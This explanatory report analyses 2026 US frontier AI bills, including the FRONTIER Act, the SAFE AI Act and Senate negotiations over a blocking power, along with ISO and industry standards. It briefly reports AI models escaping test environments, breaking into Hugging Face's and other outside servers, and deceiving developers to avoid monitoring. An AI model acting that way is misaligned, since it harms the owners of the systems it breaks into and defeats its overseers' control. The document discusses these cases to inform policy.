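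On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the frontier part separately as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Together with their four cosponsors, they were three Republicans and three Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The draft was 269 pages long, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is 74 pages long.

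The table compares the two versions. Details of the June draft come mainly from another commentary, *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, and from the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, in three tiers |
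| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one | Same, and it must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Audits | Twice a year for large developers | Yearly for large developers; the very large also need an assessment at least every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | $1 million | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
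| Enforcing office | CAISI would license the auditors | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules and license evaluators; federal and state attorneys general could sue |
| State laws | Overrides certain laws for three years | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

The July bill defines a large developer as one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Both definitions count the finances of affiliated companies.

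A developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells nothing would not qualify. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* pointed out this gap in the June draft and gave Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as an example. Under the July bill, such a laboratory would have to report incidents if it trained a model above the compute threshold, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor.

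### Why the compute threshold could miss leading models

Under the July bill, a model counts as "frontier" only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. A developer might train a model on 40 trillion units of text, with 200 billion parameters active for each unit. At roughly six operations per active parameter per unit, the training would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. The bill also counts later stages such as reinforcement learning, but even if those took as much computing as the original training, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, still below the threshold.

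Models below the threshold can be among the best available. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations.

Anthropic would probably still count as a frontier developer, because "most" suggests that at least one of its models exceeded the threshold. But the bill's duties apply to individual models, so Anthropic's safety framework would have to cover only the models above the threshold, and the company would not have to report incidents involving the others. A rival that kept all its models below the threshold would have no duties under the bill, even if those models were dangerous.

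The Under Secretary could not fix this problem because the bill lets that official raise the threshold but not lower it. Officials must consider better algorithms when they review the threshold, but better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. If a new method let a company match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a third of the computing, the new model would use about 3.3 × 10^25 operations and the bill would not cover it.

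The bill covers only models above its compute threshold. Revenue and spending only determine how many duties a developer above the threshold has. Congress could instead cover any general-purpose model that either exceeds the compute threshold or shows a specified dangerous capability in government tests. President Trump's June order already uses a capability threshold for hacking. Or Congress could cover every developer of general-purpose models that spends more than $1 billion on AI development, which would not require a new way to measure danger.

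### How an audit would work

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The audit closely resembles the one in Illinois' SB 315 and has similar rules on the auditor's independence.

Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough. The developer would choose one from a list of organizations that the Under Secretary had licensed. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its planned methods. It would lose the license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act.

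The evaluator could examine unredacted records, interview staff and inspect the developer's systems, including models it used only internally. The developer could set reasonable security rules to protect its secrets. If those rules or any other limits seriously restricted the work, the evaluator would have to describe them in its report.

The evaluator would then decide whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. This standard sets no upper limit on risk. For example, an evaluator who expected $100 billion in benefits could accept a 5 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $50 billion. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk of a new model, so two competent evaluators could easily disagree.

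Suppose an evaluator reports on March 1 that a company's monitoring is too weak to catch criminals using its model to break into hospitals. The company and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time. By March 15 the company must tell the evaluator what it has done or intends to do. The evaluator has another week to say whether the response is adequate. By March 31 the company must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the evaluator's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

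The bill sets fines for missing these deadlines, refusing access or lying about corrective action, but it does not clearly require the company to follow the evaluator's advice. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase might support such a duty, but it appears in a list of rules for evaluators.

A bad report could still hurt the company. Customers could read the published version, and a hospital's lawyers could cite it after an attack. The Under Secretary could order another assessment or tighten the minimum requirements for every developer's framework. If the evaluator found the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary for a possible emergency order.

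The bill protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except when their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The protection could encourage qualified firms to enter a risky business, but it also removes a reason to be careful. The bill does not give developers the same protection.

The assessments would also take time to begin. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If, in January 2028, the Under Secretary licensed the first evaluator with room for a client, the very large developers would have until January 2029 to hire one. The requirement would never take effect if no organization qualified.

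Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) anticipated this problem in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The group argues that the government should provide independent assessments itself at first, because no private market for them exists yet. Under its proposal, officials could later hand the work to approved private firms. The July bill provides for approved private firms but not for government assessments in the meantime.

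### Government assignment and corrective orders

Two changes to the July bill would make the assessments much stronger. The first is for the Under Secretary to assign an evaluator to each company and charge the company for the work. Evaluators would then have less reason to fear that criticizing a company would lose them the next contract. Officials could also rotate evaluators, so that a new one might catch what the previous one missed.

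Assigning evaluators has risks too. An official might choose an evaluator with little experience of a developer's models, or assign an especially harsh one to a company the administration disliked. Anthropic's quarrels with the Trump administration show why developers might worry about this. Random assignment among qualified evaluators would avoid much of the problem.

The second change would let the Under Secretary issue corrective orders. In the hospital case, an order could require better monitoring by June 1 and impose a daily fine until the company installed it. Under the July bill, the government's main way to force a change to a particular model is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Weak monitoring that makes a disaster somewhat more likely next year might not qualify. A corrective order would suit that problem, but it would make officials responsible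 for technical decisions they might get wrong.

### Incident reports

The July bill would require developers to report four kinds of incident: theft of a model's trained parameters or other unauthorized access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Members of the public could also file confidential reports.

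The bill's provision on loss of control could be much broader than the state laws. If a model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network, the developer might have to report it even if nobody was hurt. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that it still had control because it could shut the model down.

Vague definitions have caused trouble in earlier reporting laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in comments on an OpenAI policy proposal that officials still have not settled what counts as a reportable incident under a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. If an AI reporting law were similarly unclear, cautious companies might report trivial problems while others stayed silent.

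Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so these summaries could give officials earlier warning than public reports. The Under Secretary would send Congress and the President a yearly report with combined, anonymous information about incidents, with the first due by January 1, 2028.

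### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on the basis of current facts. Each order would have to list the conditions for lifting it, so Anthropic would have known in June what it had to do.

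The company could ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. But a court could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the controls on Anthropic did, could therefore take effect and end without any judge examining the evidence.

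This process would be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by citing another danger, such as diversion to a foreign military. They could also use export controls on models below the compute threshold, to which neither the bill's duties nor its protections would apply.

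### Which state rules the July bill overrides

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of laws that the July bill is meant to override. States could still enforce general consumer protection laws and rules for children. Their attorneys general could request federal incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. A state would have to pause its case if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violation.

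The clause may override more than the bill regulates. It bars states from requiring incident reports about any AI model, even one that does not exceed 10^26 operations. Congress could therefore require no incident reports about models below that threshold while preventing states from requiring them. A state could argue that, for frameworks and audits, the clause covers only frontier models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of those models.

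### Who lobbied and what changed

Groups representing industry, civil society and labor objected to the June draft, the Washington Examiner reported. A safety group complained that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House or even leave committee, partly because Democratic leaders on AI opposed it.

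The draft's preemption of state laws drew some of the most detailed criticism. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thought the draft had the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress changed its sweeping preemption.

The July bill won more support. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked its flexibility. He argued in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed evaluators can update their methods as the technology changes, whereas technical standards written into a statute are hard to amend. ARI wanted changes to the bill and titled its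 response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

OpenAI endorsed the plan for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In 2025 the company had asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, so accepting mandatory audits was a real change. But the endorsement was less of a concession because the July bill would also replace the state laws on frontier models, let OpenAI choose its evaluator, and give it a formal hearing if officials suspended a model.

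The July bill does not require an evaluation by CAISI before release. That requirement was central to OpenAI's own federal proposal, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Under that proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the evaluation ran late.

The narrower preemption is the change most likely to have come from lobbying. Critics had objected publicly to the June version, and the sponsors changed it within seven weeks. Purser credited "substantial engagement and feedback", although an advocate has reason to say that engagement worked. The sponsors also needed votes from Democrats who opposed the draft, so they might have narrowed it without lobbying. The July version covers fewer subjects, but it is stronger in one respect because it drops the three-year limit.

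There is less evidence about where the shorter deadline for incident reports came from. The sponsors may have copied the 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws. ARI wanted the government to approve private assessors, but the June draft already provided for licensed evaluators, so ARI's later praise for that provision is not evidence that ARI brought it about.

After models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules to the bill on containing models during testing. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he was pushing for a committee vote in September. LegiScan's record that month showed only that House leaders had sent the bill to two committees.

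### Trahan's November revision

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The most important change is that, by late November, Trahan wanted the bill to set a federal minimum and leave stronger state rules in place.

ARI and many state officials had asked for this, but the elections explain Trahan's change of position at least as well as lobbying does. Democrats had just won control of the House, so she no longer needed as many Republican votes there. Lobbying would be a more convincing explanation if she had changed her position before November.

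A floor would also make the compute threshold less harmful, because states could require safety frameworks for models below 10^26 operations or use their own capability threshold. But developers would lose the uniform national rules that were a major attraction of the July bill, so OpenAI may not support the new version even though it supported that one.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer (D-Va.), Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision. Beyer had led a bipartisan call for urgent AI regulation in September, as reported in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026).

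The outline has much in common with the FRONTIER Act. The proposal would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government could fine violators and use emergency powers against models that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

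The SAFE AI Act differs from the July bill mainly in the government's role in testing. Under the Act, government evaluators would test models against government standards before release, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. The July bill relies on private evaluators and has no routine government test. Maloy also wants "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work, so the SAFE AI Act may combine government testing with some private review.

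If the government tested models, companies would not choose their own evaluators, and officials could use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. But testing would depend heavily on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that OpenAI's proposed CAISI evaluation would have real force only if the agency could keep pace with every frontier release. An understaffed office with the power to stop releases could delay safe models, or rush its tests and approve dangerous ones.

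Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders, which gives lobbyists a chance to influence the definitions, deadlines and thresholds while the bill is still being written.

### Prospects in the new Congress

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not become law expire with it. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it, and the SAFE AI Act would probably begin as a new bill. Democratic control of the House should help both. Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two that received the July bill, and her party will decide which bills the committee considers.

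The Senate and the President are bigger obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support even with a majority there. Trump has called for one national standard and could veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place. Rep. Jay Obernolte may also object to such a bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, his office's announcement of the July bill, presented uniform national rules as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

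At least one House Republican, Maloy, will accept a federal floor, and she argues that Utah should be able to set its own safeguards. A compromise could keep the parts that both bills share, use government evaluators until enough private ones qualify, and let one federal incident report replace separate state reports. Preemption would be harder to settle, because a concession large enough to win Trump's support could lose many of the Democrats who wanted a floor.

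## The Senate draft giving government power to block a model

Three senators negotiated a bill that would let the federal government block the release of a frontier model it considered unsafe, while House members worked on audits and incident reports. The senators had not agreed on a text when the November 2026 elections changed control of the Senate. OpenAI's chief executive had been among the first to propose such a power to Congress, before the senators' talks began.

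### From licensing to mandatory testing

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. He also proposed safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and audits by independent experts. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a framework for a licensing body.

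Two years later, Altman opposed requiring approval before release. By then the Chinese developer DeepSeek had nearly matched the best American models, and Republicans opposed to Biden's AI rules controlled Washington. OpenAI also had more products to sell and closer rivals, so a delay would have hurt it more. Any of these could explain the reversal. In 2026 the company moved partway back, proposing that the government evaluate models before release but have no power to block them.

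On September 29, 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over whatever it needed, including code, training data and trained parameters. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

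Under the bill, the department would test a model, using people as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give the developer a report on the risks. The bill does not require the model to pass, so a company that had met every request could release it even if the report was alarming. Officials might still gain some informal power to delay a release, because the bill sets no limit on how much they can ask for.

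The program would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The Secretary would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" and noted that it provides no new funding.

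The bill's definitions need work. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover many ordinary software bugs. The department could propose replacing the compute threshold, but only Congress could approve the change, so the bill could miss the same capable models as the FRONTIER Act.

Almost a year later, the bill had not had a vote. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold one, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

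### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks

By then Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota were working on a stronger measure. AI agents had recently broken into outside systems, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning publicly that AI's developers believed it could kill everyone. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week.

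The terms came out through Reuters, mostly from unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described four main parts:

- Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe.
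- A company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks, such as someone using a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. She could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

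The talks soon stalled. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the post-election session. According to Stan, Cruz had already canceled a vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

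The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and there is still no public sign of one as of early December. In January Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's schedule and the Commerce Committee, so Democrats will have less reason to accept preemption of state laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, has offered her own plan for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

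Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote in a letter to the candidates for party leader that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. A veto by President Trump would be harder to overcome, because an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. In September he said existing law was adequate and called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

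### How a duty of care works

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The idea comes from negligence law, under which an injured person sues afterward and must prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. Suing afterward works badly for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Under the Senate draft, the Commerce Secretary could require a developer to supply evidence of care before anyone was hurt.

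Suppose a developer finds that, with its new model's help, people with basic laboratory training are twice as likely to complete a harmless task that stands in for making a dangerous virus. The developer then knows about the risk, so it can't later claim that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

If the Secretary asked for proof, the developer would probably have to show that it had tested the model competently, chosen safeguards suited to the danger and checked that they worked. Its evidence might include the laboratory study, a record of outside biologists trying to get past the filter on dangerous questions, and its rules for which scientists may use an unfiltered version. It would also have to explain why it had rejected other precautions, such as removing some virology papers from the training data.

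Courts often judge reasonableness by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of the precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the loss, L.

If a better filter cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, it would prevent 0.0008 × $1 trillion = $800 million in expected harm each year. Leaving it out would be plainly unreasonable. But if both probabilities were 100 times smaller, the benefit would fall to $8 million and the company could defend leaving it out. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability of an event that has never happened.

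A written standard would narrow the argument between the company and the Secretary, because the company could show that it had taken the required steps and the Secretary could point to any it had skipped. The standard could require developers of such models to filter specified kinds of questions, verify the identity of scientists with unfiltered access, and have outsiders attack the filter for a set number of hours. Much of this list could come from NIST's guidance on misuse, although that guidance leaves each developer to decide how much risk to accept.

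Congress would still have to decide how much protection from liability a company gets for meeting the standard. Judges usually treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the boats lacked working radios, even though few tugs carried them. If Congress instead made compliance a complete defense, known as a safe harbor, a company that met the standard could escape liability even if it knew its filter was failing. Developers would then have much more to gain from lobbying for an easy standard.

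### How licensing differs

The Senate draft would apparently let the developer release the virus model unless officials stepped in, while a licensing law would require an official to approve the release first. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear.

| | Licensing | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs before release | Permission | Participation in government testing | Reasonable precautions |
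| What happens if officials are unsure | The model stays unreleased | The developer can release it | The developer can release it unless officials block it |
| What officials can do about a dangerous model | Refuse or revoke the license | Report the danger to the developer and advise Congress | Block the release, subject to a court challenge |

A blocking power is only useful if officials know about a model in time. The Senate draft would therefore need to require either notice to the government before release or routine testing, and Rozen's sources described neither in detail. With routine testing and a long enough waiting period, the draft would work much like a licensing requirement.

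The role of the courts is also unclear. A company's right to challenge a decision suggests that officials would act first and a judge would review the decision later, so the company would have to argue its case while its product was off the market. If officials instead needed a judge's approval first, the developer might release the model before the judge ruled. Blocking an open-weight model at that point would be ineffective, since nobody could recall the copies.

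### Who would run the tests

Stan identified the main dispute as who controls the safety tests. The draft gives the auditing power to the Commerce Department, which Cruz's committee oversees. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with "government experts", which could mean either the Commerce Department or the laboratories.

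The laboratories, most of which belong to the Energy Department, have secure buildings and scientists who study these weapons and can discuss them there. CAISI, Commerce's testing center, has more experience with the models because it already tests them under agreements with developers. It would be sensible for CAISI to manage the testing and send the weapons questions to the laboratories, as its taskforce of agencies already allows. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put everything in the Energy Department, which would have to gain much of that experience with developers in the first 90 days.

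Most of what companies asked for in this draft is not public. One of Rozen's sources was a lobbyist involved in the negotiations, so at least one client had access to terms the public hadn't seen. The developers' general positions suggest they disagreed about the central provision. In June Anthropic had called for the government to have power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI's proposal left the final decision to the developer. In 2025 Google opposed making developers liable for their users' actions, so it would have reason to want a narrow duty of care.

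On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied safety and consumer groups sent Senate leaders a public letter asking them to let the government, rather than companies, set binding standards. The groups also wanted independent evaluations before developers deployed a model, even internally, which would cover models that a block on public release would miss. Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed, along with groups that work mainly on AI risk. The letter did not specifically ask for the power to block a release, though enforceable standards could include it.

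The reported blocking power matches what Anthropic wanted, but senators had many other reasons to consider it after the summer's incidents. Without dated drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell whose requests influenced the bill.

### Objections to a blocking power

Government testing could delay releases. If developers released 24 frontier models a year and two government teams needed six weeks for each, the teams could test about 17 a year, and the backlog would grow by about seven. Congress could set a deadline after which a model may be released, but an overloaded office would then approve models by default. Hiring more staff would be better. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to hire reviewers, and approvals became faster. AI developers could afford similar fees. Another option is for officials to block a model only when they have evidence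 against it. Most releases would then face no delay, but the public would bear more of the risk.

Limiting the law to the most capable models would reduce the risk of entrenching large firms, because most startups would avoid the fixed costs of compliance, though a new competitor trying to reach the frontier would not. Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. Because they can't filter questions or suspend users, they might have to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model like the one in the virus example, or keep the model private. Either would hurt competition, but it would be worse if criminals could download the model with that knowledge intact. Regulators should at least accept different precautions from open-weight developers if those precautions work.

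An administration could use a safety law to punish a company it disliked, though the government has power over AI companies even without such a law, as the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed. Published criteria, written findings and quick access to a judge would make this misuse harder, but judges often defer to officials on national security, and a company can lose customers while it waits for a ruling. Court review also wouldn't stop officials from letting a favored company release a dangerous model, because normally only a blocked company would have a reason to sue. Regular reports to Congress on approvals as well as refusals would help expose such favoritism.

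Even a good test would produce many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. Suppose 10 of every 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be safe. Blocking all of them automatically would be a mistake. Officials could hold a flagged model briefly for closer testing and block it only if the second result confirmed the first. The risk of false alarms is a good reason to prefer the Senate approach to a fixed passing score, but it doesn't justify leaving the government without the power to block models. If a test showed that the virus model could guide a novice through the whole process, uncertainty about other models would not be a reason to release it.

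### The proposed select committee

Some Democrats think the Senate needs a new committee before it can handle such a law. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In the House, Ted Lieu privately suggested a similar committee to Democratic leaders, Solender reported.

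The proposal became part of the contest for Senate majority leader. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and urged them to consider a select committee with enough resources to keep up with AI. He also wanted more outside evaluation of models and asked them to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to create rules.

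Van Hollen preferred a joint House-Senate committee, along with stronger oversight by existing committees, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. His plan included mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers. He also wanted to change Senate procedures so that powerful companies could not stall bills indefinitely, Popli (2026) reported in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*.

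A select committee could hire technical staff and question companies in one place about cyberattacks, weapons and finance, which would help because these subjects now fall to several committees. But unless the Senate gave it authority to write bills, the existing committees would still control the legislation. If it did get that authority, the existing committees would lose some of theirs and might resist. Lobbyists would also have fewer members to persuade. Van Hollen's procedural changes would do more than a select committee for a bill that had majority support but could not get a vote.

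Schumer won the leadership election on December 1, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). In the fall of 2023, when he last led the Senate, he held nine closed forums on AI with executives, researchers and advocates. The forums led to a policy "roadmap" in May 2024 but no law on frontier models. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a consequential mistake. They had objected to off-the-record meetings in a June 2023 letter to Schumer. Closed meetings can make it easier for senators to admit what they don't understand, but they also hide what companies ask for. Public hearings on a published draft would let outsiders compare those requests with the final text.

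## Standards written by private bodies and the plan for an industry regulator

Private organizations have written AI standards without waiting for Congress. The best known are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, and a series of technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading developers. Neither sets a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration considered going further with an industry regulator that would test frontier models before release.

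### How countries and companies wrote ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, wrote the standard. The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. The American National Standards Institute represents the United States and runs the subcommittee's secretariat.

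Experts from the member countries write a draft, and the countries send comments until the text is ready for a ballot. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

American companies take part through a committee that prepares the country's comments and votes. The committee charges a membership fee, and its members include large technology companies and federal agencies such as NIST. A multinational company can also put employees forward in other countries where it has offices, so the rule of one vote per country limits its influence less than it seems to.

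### What a certificate covers

An ISO 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures for managing AI and provides little information about any particular model. The company writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and considers how its systems could affect people. It then chooses from a list of 38 controls and must justify leaving any out.

A company seeking an ISO certificate hires a certification firm, because ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. The firm's auditors first read the company's documents and later interview staff and check a sample of records. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

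Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help. Company policy requires a vice president to weigh the results before release, and the vice president approves the model because a rival already sells a similar one. The auditors would look for the test record, the risk assessment and the approval. They could object if one was missing, but the standard has no passing score, and the company decides how much risk it will accept. The company could also have its cloud business certified and leave out its research laboratory.

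Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned an ISO 42001 certificate. The company still received the Commerce Department's order in June 2026, which was based on how well one model's safeguards worked.

A certificate is still useful to a customer who wants to know that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk, but it becomes a problem if a law treats it as proof of safety. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since replaced, offered a legal defense to companies that followed ISO 42001 or NIST's framework and corrected the violations they found. A similar defense in a law on catastrophic risk could protect the developer of the hospital-hacking model because it had completed the required paperwork.

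### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the launch that the forum would not lobby. Experts from the member companies help the forum's staff write technical reports that advise those same companies.

The forum's 2025 reports cover dangerous capabilities, ways to test for them, safeguards and outside assessments. They establish some common terms and a general sequence of work. A developer should decide in advance which capabilities would worry it, test for them as the model improves, and add safeguards before the model passes the threshold. The members have also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats.

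The reports leave the hardest decisions to each company. Two members could both promise extra safeguards for a model that gives "significant" help to hackers, then use different tests and set different thresholds for what counts as significant. The forum has no power to inspect a member or punish one that ignores the reports. If the members tried to fix this by agreeing to delay certain models, they could face an antitrust lawsuit, since competitors generally may not agree to hold back products.

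### The proposal for an industry regulator

A self-regulatory organization can solve some of these problems. It is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under government supervision. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed one for AI in April 2026. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper.

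The idea gained momentum on July 14, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The essay proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would choose the benchmarks that determine whether a model is "Frontier-class" and test for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown in development.

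*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the proposal. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", which committed them to little. Even David Sacks said at first that the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

Despite the praise, three chief executives disagreed about who should have the final word, according to a comparison of their plans in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the first day to block a model. Altman wanted an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Hassabis would have put an industry-funded body in charge and made compliance mandatory only later.

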